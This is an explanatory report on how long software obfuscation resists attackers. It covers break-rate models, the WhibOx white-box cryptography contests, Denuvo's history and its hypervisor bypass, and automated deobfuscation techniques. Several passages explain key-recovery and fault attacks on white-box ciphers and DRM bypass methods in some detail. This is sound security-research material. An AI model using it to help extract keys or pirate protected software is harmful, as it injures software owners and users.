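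Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, report an experiment in which students attempted two attack tasks on clear and obfuscated versions of two C programs. With VarMerge, a data obfuscation that merges several variables into one, the number of successful attacks per unit of time fell to a sixth. Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, describe this result as a sixfold delay, but the rate would also fall to a sixth if the attacks took no longer and only a sixth as many succeeded. The students did need significantly more time with VarMerge, so at least part of the effect was delay.

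Even if obfuscation reliably multiplied attack time by six, an owner could estimate how many hours an attack would take only by knowing the time for the unprotected program. A one-hour attack would take six hours, which would deter hardly anyone with a reason to try, while a two-month attack would take a year. It is also unclear whether the factors for two techniques can be multiplied, since an attacker may find a single way around both.

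Regano and colleagues tested a combination of techniques with 152 master's students at the Politecnico di Torino. The students had to understand small C programs, including an arithmetic quiz and a converter from numerals to English words. An obfuscation tool had flattened the control flow of the protected versions. In some of them, opaque predicates also disguised the variable that determines which block the central dispatcher runs next. Regano and colleagues report that complexity measures correlated with the chance of a successful attack.

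This partly answers De Sutter's criticism, because it links at least some of the measures to what attackers achieve. But the students worked from source code, while most real attackers start from compiled programs. Regano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sutherland and colleagues, in which measures computed on source code were inadequate for estimating the delay when people attacked compiled programs.

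There is much less evidence about professionals. In *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*, Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017) analysed three reports by professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their products. The testers worked for the industrial partners of Aspire, a European research project, and attacked protected industrial code. Kochberger and colleagues list six experts, a 30-day duration, and real mobile software with seven to nine protections per sample.

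The analysis was qualitative, and three reports would be too few to calculate a success rate. It describes how professionals divide their work: they study the code, choose and customise tools, build the attack, and defeat the protections or work around them. De Sutter adds that the most experienced testers skipped static analysis when they had to extract a cryptographic key, because they assumed that the protections would make it too hard. The protections deterred these testers from using static analysis, but making it twice as difficult would not have added to their work.

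These studies can't support a general estimate of how long a dedicated attacker needs. Kochberger and colleagues count only three experiments with professional protection experts and five papers whose experiments lasted at least one working day. They also report that the makers of commercial protection tools don't let independent researchers evaluate the tools and publish the results, so the strongest products are largely missing from the literature. Estimates based on human labour may also go out of date quickly. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI agents understood two small programs about as well as top human reverse engineers, and much faster.

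### The break rate

The deterrence condition describes a single decision to attack. "When, not whether" is a claim about what happens over time as attackers keep trying, and the break rate can express it mathematically. Let λ(*t*) be the break rate at time *t*. A protection that has lasted until then survives the next short interval d*t* with a probability of 1 − λ(*t*) d*t*. Multiplying these probabilities for all the intervals from release to time *t* gives the chance of surviving that long:

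*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(*s*) d*s*)

The integral is the break rate added up over time. If this sum levels off, the protection has some chance of lasting for ever, so the eventual-break claim is equivalent to saying that the sum grows without limit.

If one team has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the protection each month, the protection has a 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, chance of surviving six months. With five independent teams, each with the same chance, this falls to 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent. If better obfuscation halved each team's monthly chance to 5 per cent, the protection would still have only a 21 per cent chance of surviving six months against all five. A valuable target can attract more attackers faster than its owner can reduce each one's chance of success.

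The claim that protection will eventually be broken assumes that attackers stay interested, but many programs lose their appeal as they age. Suppose the break rate starts at 0.1 a month and falls by 10 per cent every month. The monthly rates add up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, which approaches 1. The chance that nobody ever breaks the protection is then exp(−1), or 37 per cent. If five times as much interest raised the starting rate to 0.5, and the rate fell at the same speed, the sum would approach 5 and the chance would drop to 0.7 per cent.

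Attackers' interest can also fade too slowly to prevent an eventual break. If the break rate is 0.1 in the first month, 0.1/2 in the second, 0.1/3 in the third and so on, the sum of the rates grows without limit, so a break is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the protection has a 47 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 months, or more than 83 years.

### Can the success rate fall to zero?

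The example of AES shows that lasting interest isn't enough if the attempts have almost no chance of success. The slogan holds only if there is also a chance of success that doesn't shrink as the attempts continue.

If a team spends $30,000 a month attacking a program worth $500,000 to it, and has a constant 10 per cent chance of success each month, each month's work has an expected return of $50,000. The money already spent does not affect the decision, so the team has as much reason to continue in the twentieth month as it had to start. If nothing changes, the team will almost certainly succeed.

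In practice, attackers learn about their chances from failure. Suppose the team thinks there is an even chance that its methods can defeat the protection at all. If they can, each month brings a 20 per cent chance of success, so the chance in the first month is again 10 per cent. After four failed months, the probability that the methods can work has dropped to 29 per cent, and the chance of success in the next month to 5.8 per cent. The expected return is now about $29,000, less than a month's costs, so the team should give up. The team had good reason to start and kept going after several failures, but its overall chance of success was only about 30 per cent.

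The same uncertainty weakens the argument that more teams make a break more likely. Five teams that rely on the same methods will all fail if those methods can't work. Even if all five never gave up, the protection would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving six months, compared with 4 per cent against fully independent teams (see table).

| Assumed break rate | Survives 6 months | Survives 24 months | Never broken |
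|---|---|---|---|
| One team, 10% chance a month | 53% | 8% | 0% |
| Five independent teams, 10% each | 4% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| Rate of 0.1 a month, falling by 10% a month | 63% | 40% | 37% |
| Rate of 0.1 divided by the number of the month | 78% | 69% | 0% |
| One team, even chance that its methods can work, then 20% a month | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| Five teams that share those methods | 50% | 50% | 50% |

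But attack methods improve. A team that gave up may return with a better tool, or a newcomer may bring an approach that none of the five had tried. Either would raise the break rate again, perhaps years after the release. Permanent survival remains possible only if these increases become rare enough for the sum to level off.

### Protections that change

The slogan also assumes that the protection stays the same during an attack. Regano and colleagues note that an attack may fail in practice because a new version of the software forces attackers to "(almost) start over". For this reason, Ceccato and colleagues describe obfuscation as one part of a defence that also includes regular updates, which limit the time each attack has to succeed. They add that to schedule the updates properly, a provider has to estimate how long the obfuscation will hold.

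Updates help only if attackers make progress that an update can destroy. In the example of the constant 10 per cent chance a month, a team in its sixth month is no closer to success than in its first, so it would lose nothing by starting again. Real attacks usually require some study first. Suppose a team needs two months to learn its way around a program and then has a 20 per cent chance of success each month. Without updates, the protection has an 11 per cent chance of surviving a year. If an update every three months wipes out the team's progress, the team gets only four productive months in the year, and the chance of survival rises to 41 per cent. With an update every two months, the team never gets a productive month.

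An update may destroy little of an attacker's progress. Attackers keep their tools and their general understanding of the program, and the owner's changes may leave most of the code as it was. Updates work best when the owner can refuse to serve old versions, as the operator of an online game or a pay-television service can. The owner of an on-device model that works offline can't do this. An attacker can keep the January version and work on it all year, and a later update can't remove the weights from that file.

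## How long protected programs have survived

Nobody keeps a general record of how long obfuscated programs last. Owners rarely announce a break, and an attacker who extracts a secret usually has reason to keep quiet. The WhibOx contests and Denuvo, a protection for PC games, are unusually well documented. The WhibOx organisers timed how long programs with hidden keys withstood attack by cryptographers. Denuvo's history is public because the people who defeat it distribute the results.

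### The WhibOx contests

Payment apps and video players use white-box cryptography to hide a cipher's key, because they have to run the cipher on the customer's device. Stanley Chow and three colleagues published the first designs in 2003. They turned the cipher into a network of lookup tables and scrambled the values passing between them, so that no single table contained any information about the key. Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi broke the AES version in 2004 by analysing several tables together, and attackers soon broke the designs that followed.

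Some companies then built their own versions and kept the designs secret. ECRYPT-CSA's *The WhibOx Contest* (2017) was meant to test such designs against the best available attackers. A designer chose a key for AES-128, the version of the cipher with a 128-bit key, hid it in a program written in C and uploaded the source code. The server immediately published the program for anyone to download, and an attacker broke it by recovering the key and submitting it. Designers and attackers could remain anonymous and didn't have to explain their methods.

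A program earned one point for its first day unbroken, two for its second and so on, for a total of *n*(*n*+1)/2 points after *n* days. An attacker who broke it received its score at that time, and only each attacker's best score counted.

These rules made survival time easy to measure. Timing began when the server published the program, and a submitted key was either right or wrong, so nobody could dispute what counted as a break. Attackers had permission to try, and all received the same files. The scoring may have lengthened the recorded times a little, because a program's value rose until someone submitted its key and then began to fall. An attacker who had already found the key could therefore gain points by waiting another day, unless somebody else submitted it first.

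Designers submitted 94 programs in 2017, and attackers broke them all. The winner, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, scored 406 points, which corresponds to surviving for 28 days. The next two designers' best programs lasted 12 and 11 days. Only seven designers on the scoreboard had a program that lasted longer than a day. CryptoExperts' *WhibOx 2019* (2019) reports nearly 200 contestants and 900 breaks, so on average about nine attackers extracted the key from each program. The winning program was much harder to break, as only one team earned its 406 points and no other attacker scored above 78.

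The second contest, which CryptoExperts and Cybercrypt (2019) organised, kept the task but gave more points to small, fast programs. The organisers' slides, WhibOx (2019), give the limits as 20 megabytes for the finished program, another 20 for the memory it used, and one second per run. These limits left plenty of room for protection, since an ordinary AES routine takes a few kilobytes and far less than a thousandth of a second.

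Designers submitted 27 programs, and three remained unbroken when the contest closed. Attackers were invited in the slides to keep trying the "standing challenges" of Biryukov and Udovenko, who had won again. They did, and broke the last three programs 51 days after publication. The organisers had also offered points for decrypting a message without finding the key, which would be enough to watch a film. Attackers managed this only on programs that had already been completely broken, so the easier goal offered no shortcut.

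The 2021 and 2024 contests replaced AES with ECDSA, a method for digital signatures. The program signs messages, and the attacker has to find the signing key.

| Contest | Hidden key | Programs | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES-128 | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES-128 | 27 | 51 days, past the end of the contest |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | at most 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | almost 5 days |

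Professional teams broke many of the programs. According to the WhibOx (2021) scoreboard, IDEMIA, a maker of payment cards and identity documents, broke 92 of the 97 programs. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) broke 90, and the card maker Giesecke+Devrient broke 85. In 2024 a team of BSI staff and the independent researcher Aron Gohr broke 46 of 47, under rules that barred them from attacking their own work. The matching scores in WhibOx (2024) indicate that the two best design teams, IDEMIA's and the BSI-Gohr team, broke each other's programs. First prize was $600, so money can't have been the main motive.

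### Finding a key without understanding the code

Many of these attacks need little reverse engineering. In 2016 Joppe Bos and three colleagues showed that a method first used on smart cards breaks most white-box designs automatically. The smart card version measures how much power the chip draws while it encrypts, but an attacker on a computer can record the actual values that the program reads and writes.

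Suppose an attacker runs a white-box AES program on 1,000 random inputs and records these values each time. AES starts by combining each of the 16 input bytes with one byte of the key, and then looks up the result in a public substitution table *S*. For one byte, this gives

*S*(*x* ⊕ *k*)

where *x* is the input byte, *k* the key byte and ⊕ an addition carried out bit by bit without carrying. The attacker knows *x* and *S*, and *k* has only 256 possible values. For each possible *k*, the attacker calculates what the first bit of the result would have been in all 1,000 runs, and compares these predictions with every recorded bit.

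If the guessed key byte is wrong, the predictions will match any given recorded bit about half the time. If it is right, they should match some recorded bit much more or much less often, because the program has to work with the predicted value somewhere. The attacker needn't know where, since the comparison covers everything recorded. Testing all 16 bytes takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every complete key.

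Scrambling the values often fails to hide the connection. Suppose that a design replaces every group of four bits with another group, according to a secret random table. Each scrambled bit is then 1 for eight of the 16 possible groups. It has no correlation with a given original bit only if exactly four of those eight groups have a 1 in the original position. The probability of this is

C(8,4)² / C(16,8) = 4,900 / 12,870 ≈ 38%

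where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *m*. In the other 62 per cent of cases, the two bits agree in at least ten or at most six of the 16 groups. Over 1,000 runs, an agreement of 62.5 per cent is easy to tell from one of 50. The attacker can also try all four scrambled bits and all the original ones.

Designers can defend against this by splitting each sensitive value into several random-looking parts, none of which correlates with the key by itself. Attackers then have to test combinations of recorded values, and 100,000 values form about 5 billion pairs. Cryptographers later reduced this search by tracing which values the program computes from which others, and used this method to break the three winning programs of 2019.

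ECDSA has a different weakness. To sign a message, the program computes

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is a digest of the message, *d* the signing key, *k* a secret number meant for one signature only, and *r* a public number derived from *k*. (All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number.) If the program signs two digests with the same *k*, subtracting one equation from the other removes *d* and reveals *k*, and *d* follows immediately. A host attacker can cause such a repetition by disturbing the program partway through. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, a paper prompted by the 2021 contest, reviews these fault attacks and finds that white-box ECDSA is especially open to them. This probably helps to explain why the ECDSA programs fell so much faster than the best AES ones.

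All these methods depend on the attacker knowing the algorithm. The specification of AES is public, so an attacker can predict what the program should be computing and only has to find the key. Someone who wants to learn a company's secret algorithm has no such predictions to test, so the contest times don't directly show how long that algorithm would stay secret.

The contests also differ from commercial practice in ways that favour the attackers. They published source code, whereas a company would normally ship a compiled program and surround the cipher with other defences, such as checks for debuggers. Designers couldn't update a program after uploading it. Designers' skill also varied, so the 94 programs broken in 2017 include many weak ones. However, a valuable commercial key could attract attackers with far more to gain than $600.

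White-box designs have a poor record outside the contests too. By January 2023, attackers had broken every publicly known white-box version of a standard encryption cipher. Some ciphers designed for white-box use have held up better. They use very large tables generated from a short master key, and nobody has recovered the master key from the tables. An attacker can still copy the tables and use them in place of the key, but malware would need time to send such a large file from a phone, and a firewall might detect the transfer. The size of the tables therefore helps against a thief who has broken into someone else's device, but does little against the device's owner.

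### Denuvo, 2014 to 2025

The owner of a commercial protection can usually decide when to change it. Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which belongs to the security company Irdeto, first appeared in 2014 on the football game *FIFA 15*. It combines obfuscation with checks that a game is running on a licensed machine. These checks use a fingerprint of the computer's hardware and occasional contact with Denuvo's servers.

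According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the first version of Denuvo lasted about a month, which was exceptional because pirates were used to removing protections much faster. An upgraded version then held for about a year and a half, and the main crackers almost gave up. In 2017, pirated copies again appeared on the day of release. Around 2018, Denuvo added virtualization, and each game took weeks or months to crack until crackers fully broke the protection in 2019.

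After the breaks of 2017, Denuvo's makers kept producing versions that attackers had to study from scratch. These updates brought Denuvo's best period, between 2020 and 2025, when most games that used it remained uncracked and the rest were usually cracked well after their release.

But according to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two crackers worked on Denuvo in those years, first Empress and then voices38. A game might stay uncracked because neither had got round to it. The low break rate therefore reflects both how hard the work was and how few people were willing to do it.

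These two causes are hard to separate. Tom's Hardware attributes the shortage of crackers to the work itself, which demanded a rare mix of technical skill, patience and free time, usually without pay. If so, Denuvo's difficulty was keeping people away, and the owner can fairly count the shortage as part of the protection. That protection is fragile, however, because one or two newcomers can quickly end the shortage.

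### The hypervisor bypass

Hypervisor bypasses of Denuvo appeared in December 2025 and avoided the obfuscation altogether. A crack changes the game's own code to remove or disable the protection, so the cracker first has to find the checks and work out how they operate. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that this work can take up to several months. A bypass instead changes the information the checks receive from the computer.

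The new bypass uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that sits between the hardware and the operating system. The hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's queries to the processor and returns the answers that a legitimate copy would get. However well Denuvo hides its checks, they still rely on information from a machine that the attacker controls.

A collective called MKDev demonstrated the method on *Persona 5 Royal* and published documentation, and others soon adapted it to more games. By early 2026, pirates had a working copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release, according to Tom's Hardware, or within hours, according to TorrentFreak. They had a working copy of *Crimson Desert* on its release day. Processors have supported hypervisors since the mid-2000s, and MKDev drew on public documentation, so the method may have been possible throughout Denuvo's life. Protected games may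 have survived so long from 2020 to 2025 partly because nobody had yet made it work.

In spring 2026, Maruccia reported in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that pirates could get every known PC game with Denuvo except a small group of virtual-reality titles. HotHardware similarly described all single-player Denuvo games outside virtual reality as cracked or bypassed. Maruccia's report relies on a list kept by a Reddit forum and a statement by FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games. Neither is an independent audit, but both come from people who would know which games pirates still lacked.

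A bypass makes a game playable but is less convenient than a crack. Users have to turn off important Windows security features and install a stranger's software with enough privilege that a flaw or hidden malicious function could give someone control of the whole computer. TorrentFreak also reports performance and stability problems on Intel processors. FitGirl at first refused to distribute the bypasses. After the developers removed some of the riskiest requirements, FitGirl accepted the bypasses and promised to replace them with ordinary cracks where possible.

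The bypass greatly reduced the work needed to break a game for the first time but increased the burden on each user. Some people who would have used a crack will presumably not use the bypass, so a game that pirates bypass on its first day may lose fewer sales than one they crack.

### Irdeto's response

Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was preparing updated versions of the affected games and that these would not reduce performance. It also said that it would not move Denuvo below the operating system, where the bypass works. As an ordinary application, Denuvo could still look for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor, such as unexpected processor identifiers or slow responses. Kirigiri, who releases bypasses, claimed that Denuvo could never detect them properly from that level.

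Another option is to make games contact a server more often. HotHardware repeats a social media account's claim that the publisher 2K and Denuvo might require online checks every 14 days for some titles. This would move part of the protection to a machine that the attacker doesn't own, but paying customers could no longer play offline for long periods and would lose the game altogether if the server closed.

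Ordinary cracks were also coming faster. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that voices38 released five in one day in September 2026. That one person released all five suggests that what a cracker learns from one game can speed up work on the next, although voices38 may also have stockpiled the releases.

Denuvo then sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* quotes the cracker's reply: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." DenuvOwO, a group that had released bypasses for dozens of games, disbanded, reportedly citing the case as a concern, according to VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*.

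The court allowed Denuvo to demand information from Discord, Reddit and the game distributor Valve, but this did not identify voices38. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that by November 2026, Denuvo was asking for another 90 days and turning to email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency addresses.

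Legal pressure can matter a great deal when so few people attack protected software. If one of two active crackers stops, the break rate may fall by half without any change to the software. But documentation that is already public remains available after a lawsuit, and anyone with the necessary skill can use it to continue the work.

### What a delay is worth

Publishers buy Denuvo mainly to protect the first weeks of sales, when a big game earns most of its money. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much this protection is worth in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. His sample was 86 games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

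Some games with Denuvo were cracked within days, others after months and some not at all. Volckmann used this unpredictable timing to estimate the sales lost to piracy, because pirated and unpirated games may differ in other ways that could skew a simple comparison. If the timing has little to do with how well a game would have sold, the difference in sales after a crack gives an estimate of the loss. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked sooner. Publishers don't release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of Steam reviews and players.

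The revenue a game loses to a crack depends strongly on how soon after release the crack appears. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* puts the loss at 20 per cent of revenue for a crack in the first week and 5 per cent for one after six weeks. Both heise and Tom's Hardware report that after twelve weeks a game earns so little that a crack makes almost no difference.

Press reports differ on how much revenue games lose when they are cracked. The paper's abstract, quoted in The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*, gives an average fall of 20 per cent in total revenue when a crack comes "very early on". Tom's Hardware omits that condition and applies the 20 per cent to cracked games in general over their first twelve weeks. Slashdot gives an average loss of 19 per cent, while heise reports a mean of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent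 for the first twelve weeks. Some of these figures may describe different quantities. The abstract's version, which covers only early cracks, is the safest.

On these numbers, a game that would earn $100 million without piracy loses $20 million if pirates crack it in the first week. If the protection holds for six weeks, the loss falls to $5 million, so it saves the publisher $15 million even if pirates break it in the seventh. Protection that holds for twelve weeks prevents nearly all of the loss.

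A protection can be worth having even if it may well fail within those twelve weeks. If it has a 5 per cent chance of being broken each week, the chance of a break within twelve weeks is 46 per cent. Suppose the loss from a break declines in a straight line from 20 per cent in the first week to 5 per cent in the sixth, and then to zero in the twelfth. The average loss is then about 4 per cent, and the publisher keeps an average of $16 million more than it would after a crack in the first week.

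One weakness of the estimate is that price and ratings don't capture everything that might attract a cracker. If crackers preferred the most publicized games, and sales of those games dropped faster after release anyway, the estimate would include some of that drop as a loss to piracy. Reviews and player counts are also only rough measures of sales. And since every game in the sample had Denuvo, comparing them can't show how many customers it deterred. Tom's Hardware describes complaints about poor performance and activation limits. The fees that publishers pay for Denuvo further reduce the gain.

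Publishers often seem to treat the protection as temporary. Tom's Hardware lists several games whose publishers removed Denuvo some time after release, including *Monster Hunter World* and *Resident Evil Village*. Some publishers did so after their game had been cracked or in response to complaints, but they may also want to stop paying the reported monthly charges once the main sales period has passed.

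Volckmann's data end three years before the hypervisor bypass. If bypasses on release day cost publishers as much as early cracks did, Denuvo now saves them little on the affected games. But the security risks of using a bypass may have deterred many players. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026.

The same survival time can be a success for one owner and a failure for another. A protection that lasts 51 days, as the best WhibOx programs did, would cover more than the first six weeks of a game's sales, but it would be far too short-lived for a payment app that had to keep the same key for five years. A game publisher learns of a break almost immediately, because pirates advertise it. When attackers keep a break secret, it may go undiscovered for months or years, so a protection that seems to have survived may have failed long ago.

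## How automatic analysis removes obfuscation

Cracking one Denuvo game can take months, but many steps in such work are repetitive enough to automate. An obfuscation tool applies a limited set of transformations to each program, and other software can detect and undo many of them. The main methods that don't rely on language models are pattern rules, execution tracing, symbolic execution and program synthesis. They use different evidence, so an obfuscation that stops one of them may do little to hinder another.

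### Pattern rules

The simplest deobfuscators search for known disguises and replace each one with plain code. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, already contain many rules of this sort. One deletes calculations whose results are never used. In *Loki*, Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2022) applied this rule alone to the handlers in code from VMProtect and Themida, two commercial virtualization tools. Handlers are the small routines that each carry out one instruction of the private instruction set. The rule removed between 51 and 56 per cent of the handlers' instructions, and the tools' strongest settings resisted it no better than their fastest ones.

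Rules also work well against an obfuscator that uses few formulas. Tigress, a leading academic obfuscator, used only 16 to disguise the arithmetic in 7,000 handlers, and the same 16 appeared in another batch of 7,000, so an analyst can undo them all by writing 16 rules.

But a rule matches only the obfuscation its author had in mind. According to *Towards Generic Deobfuscation of Windows API Calls*, even minor changes to an obfuscation scheme force malware analysts to adapt or rewrite their scripts. An obfuscation tool that uses new patterns for every product can easily outpace people who write rules by hand.

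### Execution tracing

Execution tracing doesn't need a list of known obfuscation techniques, because it treats any code that doesn't help turn the program's inputs into outputs as removable. *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code* (Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that works this way. The tool runs the program and records every instruction. It then marks all the values that depend on an input and, working backwards, all those that affect an output. Finally, it simplifies the recording and draws a diagram of the program's branches and loops.

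In a virtualized program, the interpreter spends a lot of its time fetching and decoding entries from a table. The table doesn't depend on the user's input, so the tool can replace this work with its result, which removes much of the virtualization. The arithmetic that the original program performed on the input remains.

The marking has to be precise. XOR, for example, compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so *x* XOR *x* is always zero. A crude tool would mark the result as dependent on the input because the calculation uses *x*, and would keep any junk built on it. Yadegari and colleagues therefore tracked every bit separately, along with the input it came from.

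The researchers tested the tool on nine malware samples and two small programs of their own, using four commercial obfuscators. They scored each result by counting how many boxes and arrows someone would have to add or delete to turn the recovered diagram into the original program's. They divided this number by the total size of the two diagrams and subtracted the result from 1, so identical diagrams score 100 per cent.

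| Obfuscator | Similarity to the original, obfuscated | Similarity after deobfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | 23% | 87% |
| EXECryptor | 9% | 86% |
| Themida | 8% | 85% |
| VMProtect | 17% | 81% |

For one worm, the recovered diagram showed a loop that compares the names of running programs with a list and shuts down any that match. An analyst can tell from this loop that the worm disables antivirus software. Other malware samples, which were already obfuscated when the team collected them, took about ten minutes each.

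These scores measure the shape of the program, and the boxes in the recovered diagrams still contained leftover instructions from the interpreter. One program scored only 46 per cent. Like other dynamic analysis, the method can fail when a program detects the recording tool and stops, and it records only the code that ran.

Tracing also has to keep a protection that takes its own input and affects the output, as OML's permission check does. But Yadegari and colleagues note that the user could tell a tracing tool to ignore chosen inputs. An attacker with one valid permission could try this on OML's check, which might then shrink to a fixed factor that works for every input.

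### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown. If a program adds 32 and then 16 to its input, the tool records the formula *input* + 48. When it reaches a branch, it passes the conditions collected so far to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. Suppose a licence check accepts a key *k* only if 3*k* + 7 = 52. The solver returns 15, so the attacker gets a working key without guessing.

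This also works on the opaque predicate described earlier, which tests whether *j*²(*j*+1)² is divisible by 4. The tool uses a solver to search for a *j* that fails the test. The solver proves that none exists, so the tool can delete the code that would run on failure.

Bardin (2017) reported an analysis of this kind on two heavily obfuscated samples of XTunnel, malware from the hack of the US Democratic National Committee. The analysis took less than three hours, required no human help and identified half of the code as junk. The malware used only two families of opaque predicate. The analysis looked back only a limited distance from each branch to keep the solver's task small, so Bardin lists long chains of dependent calculations as a countermeasure.

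A program can also have too many routes for the method to handle. Forty independent two-way branches in a row give more than a trillion. Long formulas are another problem because the solver may run out of time or memory, though tracing can help. Yadegari and colleagues used a solver to find inputs that would trigger other parts of a program. It often failed on conditions from the obfuscated recording but succeeded on those from the simplified one.

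### Program synthesis

Program synthesis is based on what code does instead of how it is written. The attacker runs a fragment of the program on many inputs, records the outputs, and uses a tool to search for a short formula that produces the same results. *Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues, 2017) uses a search method best known from game-playing programs, which builds formulas piece by piece and spends more time on the partial formulas that look most promising. *QSynth* (2020) prepares a large table of formulas in advance and uses it to replace parts of a long expression with shorter equivalents.

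*Syntia* reports that the tool recovered 489 of 500 disguised random expressions. Blazytko and colleagues had a success rate of more than 94 per cent against the arithmetic handlers of VMProtect and Themida. Junk in the code does not affect this method, because the tool never reads the code.

The length of the original formula limits Syntia. Schloegel and colleagues generated 10,000 random formulas of each length, counting every variable and operator, so that *x* + *y* has length 3. At length 7, Syntia found only about half of them, and its success rate kept falling as the formulas got longer. No short formula describes a whole AES encryption, for example, so an attacker has to cut the program into fragments that each do something simple.

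A formula that fits the recorded outputs may also be wrong. Suppose a fragment returns *x* + *y* except when *x* is 123,456,789. A random 32-bit input has about a one in four billion chance of revealing the exception, so the tool will almost certainly report *x* + *y*. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) describes such search methods as rarely sound or complete, which means they may return a wrong formula or miss a correct one. An attacker can sometimes check the formula with a solver.

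### Recovering *x* + *y*

The replacement of simple arithmetic with a mixture of arithmetic and bitwise operations is a common disguise. Yongxin Zhou and three colleagues introduced it in 2007 under the name mixed Boolean-arithmetic. An obfuscator might replace *x* + *y* with

(*x* XOR *y*) + 2(*x* AND *y*)

where AND gives 1 only in the positions where both numbers have a 1. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. Their XOR is 110, or 6, and their AND is 001, or 1. The formula gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, as it should. It works for all numbers because XOR adds each column without carrying, AND finds the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves those carries one column to the left.

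A pattern rule can undo this short disguise, but the obfuscator can produce as many longer ones as it likes. One equivalent, slightly shortened from an example by Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2022), in *Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions*, is

2((*x* AND *y*) OR (NOT *x* AND NOT *y*)) − 2(NOT *x* AND *y*) + 3(*x* XOR *y*) − 2(NOT *y*)

Both disguises are linear, meaning they add up bitwise expressions, each multiplied by a constant. Four evaluations are enough to identify any linear expression in two variables, whatever its length.

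To see why, consider a single column of bits. Either both variables have a 0 there, or only *x* has a 1, or only *y* has a 1, or both do. Let *N*, *X*, *Y* and *B* be the numbers that have a 1 in exactly the columns of each kind, in that order. Every bitwise expression is then a sum of some of these four numbers. For instance, *x* XOR *y* is *X* + *Y*, *x* AND *y* is *B*, and NOT *x* is *N* + *Y*. Any linear expression therefore reduces to

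*pN* + *qX* + *rY* + *sB*

with only four unknown constants. Setting each variable to 0 or 1 gives four equations to find them. When both are 0, every bit of *N* is 1, which is how computers store −1, and *X*, *Y* and *B* are zero. The result is −*p*. When *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, the last column moves from *N* to *X*, so *N* is −2, *X* is 1 and the result is *q* − 2*p*. In the same way, the other two evaluations give *r* − 2*p* and *s* − 2*p*.

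| *x* | *y* | Result in terms of the constants | Result of either disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −*p* | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | *q* − 2*p* | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | *r* − 2*p* | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | *s* − 2*p* | 2 |

So *p* is 0, *q* and *r* are 1, and *s* is 2, which makes the expression *X* + *Y* + 2*B*. Since *x* is *X* + *B* and *y* is *Y* + *B*, this equals *x* + *y*.

Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler published a simplifier called SiMBA that uses this method. It solved all 10,000 expressions in a public test set, averaging 0.24 milliseconds with two variables and 1.5 milliseconds with five. The number of evaluations doubles with each added variable, but five variables still need only 32. Both authors worked at Denuvo, which sells software protection.

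The method can fail when the expression isn't linear. For example, the product *xy* equals *x* AND *y* when both inputs are 0 or 1, but with 5 and 3 the product is 15 and the AND is 1. An obfuscator can therefore defeat SiMBA by using products or by putting arithmetic inside the bitwise operations. Newer simplifiers can handle some of these expressions. The SiMBA team followed it in 2023 with GAMBA, which accepts general expressions, and *Deobfuscation of Semi-Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) extends SiMBA to another class.

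### Defences aimed at the tools

In 2016 Sebastian Banescu and four colleagues proposed range dividers, which are branches that overload symbolic execution. A range divider splits the possible inputs into ranges and gives each range a differently obfuscated version of the same calculation. Unlike the false branch of an opaque predicate, every version can run, so a solver can't rule any out. But a host attacker who records one run follows only one route through the branches. Schloegel and colleagues also argue that existing defences against tracing and symbolic execution either slow the program too much or disappear when a compiler optimises the code.

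Another defence is to nest virtual machines, so that one interpreter runs another, which runs the program. This multiplies the slowdown but gave little protection against tracing. Yadegari and colleagues tested four small programs with two or three layers, and their tool raised the average similarity to the original from 5 to 84 per cent. The extra layers made the recordings longer, but what they added was again mostly interpretation, which the tool could remove.

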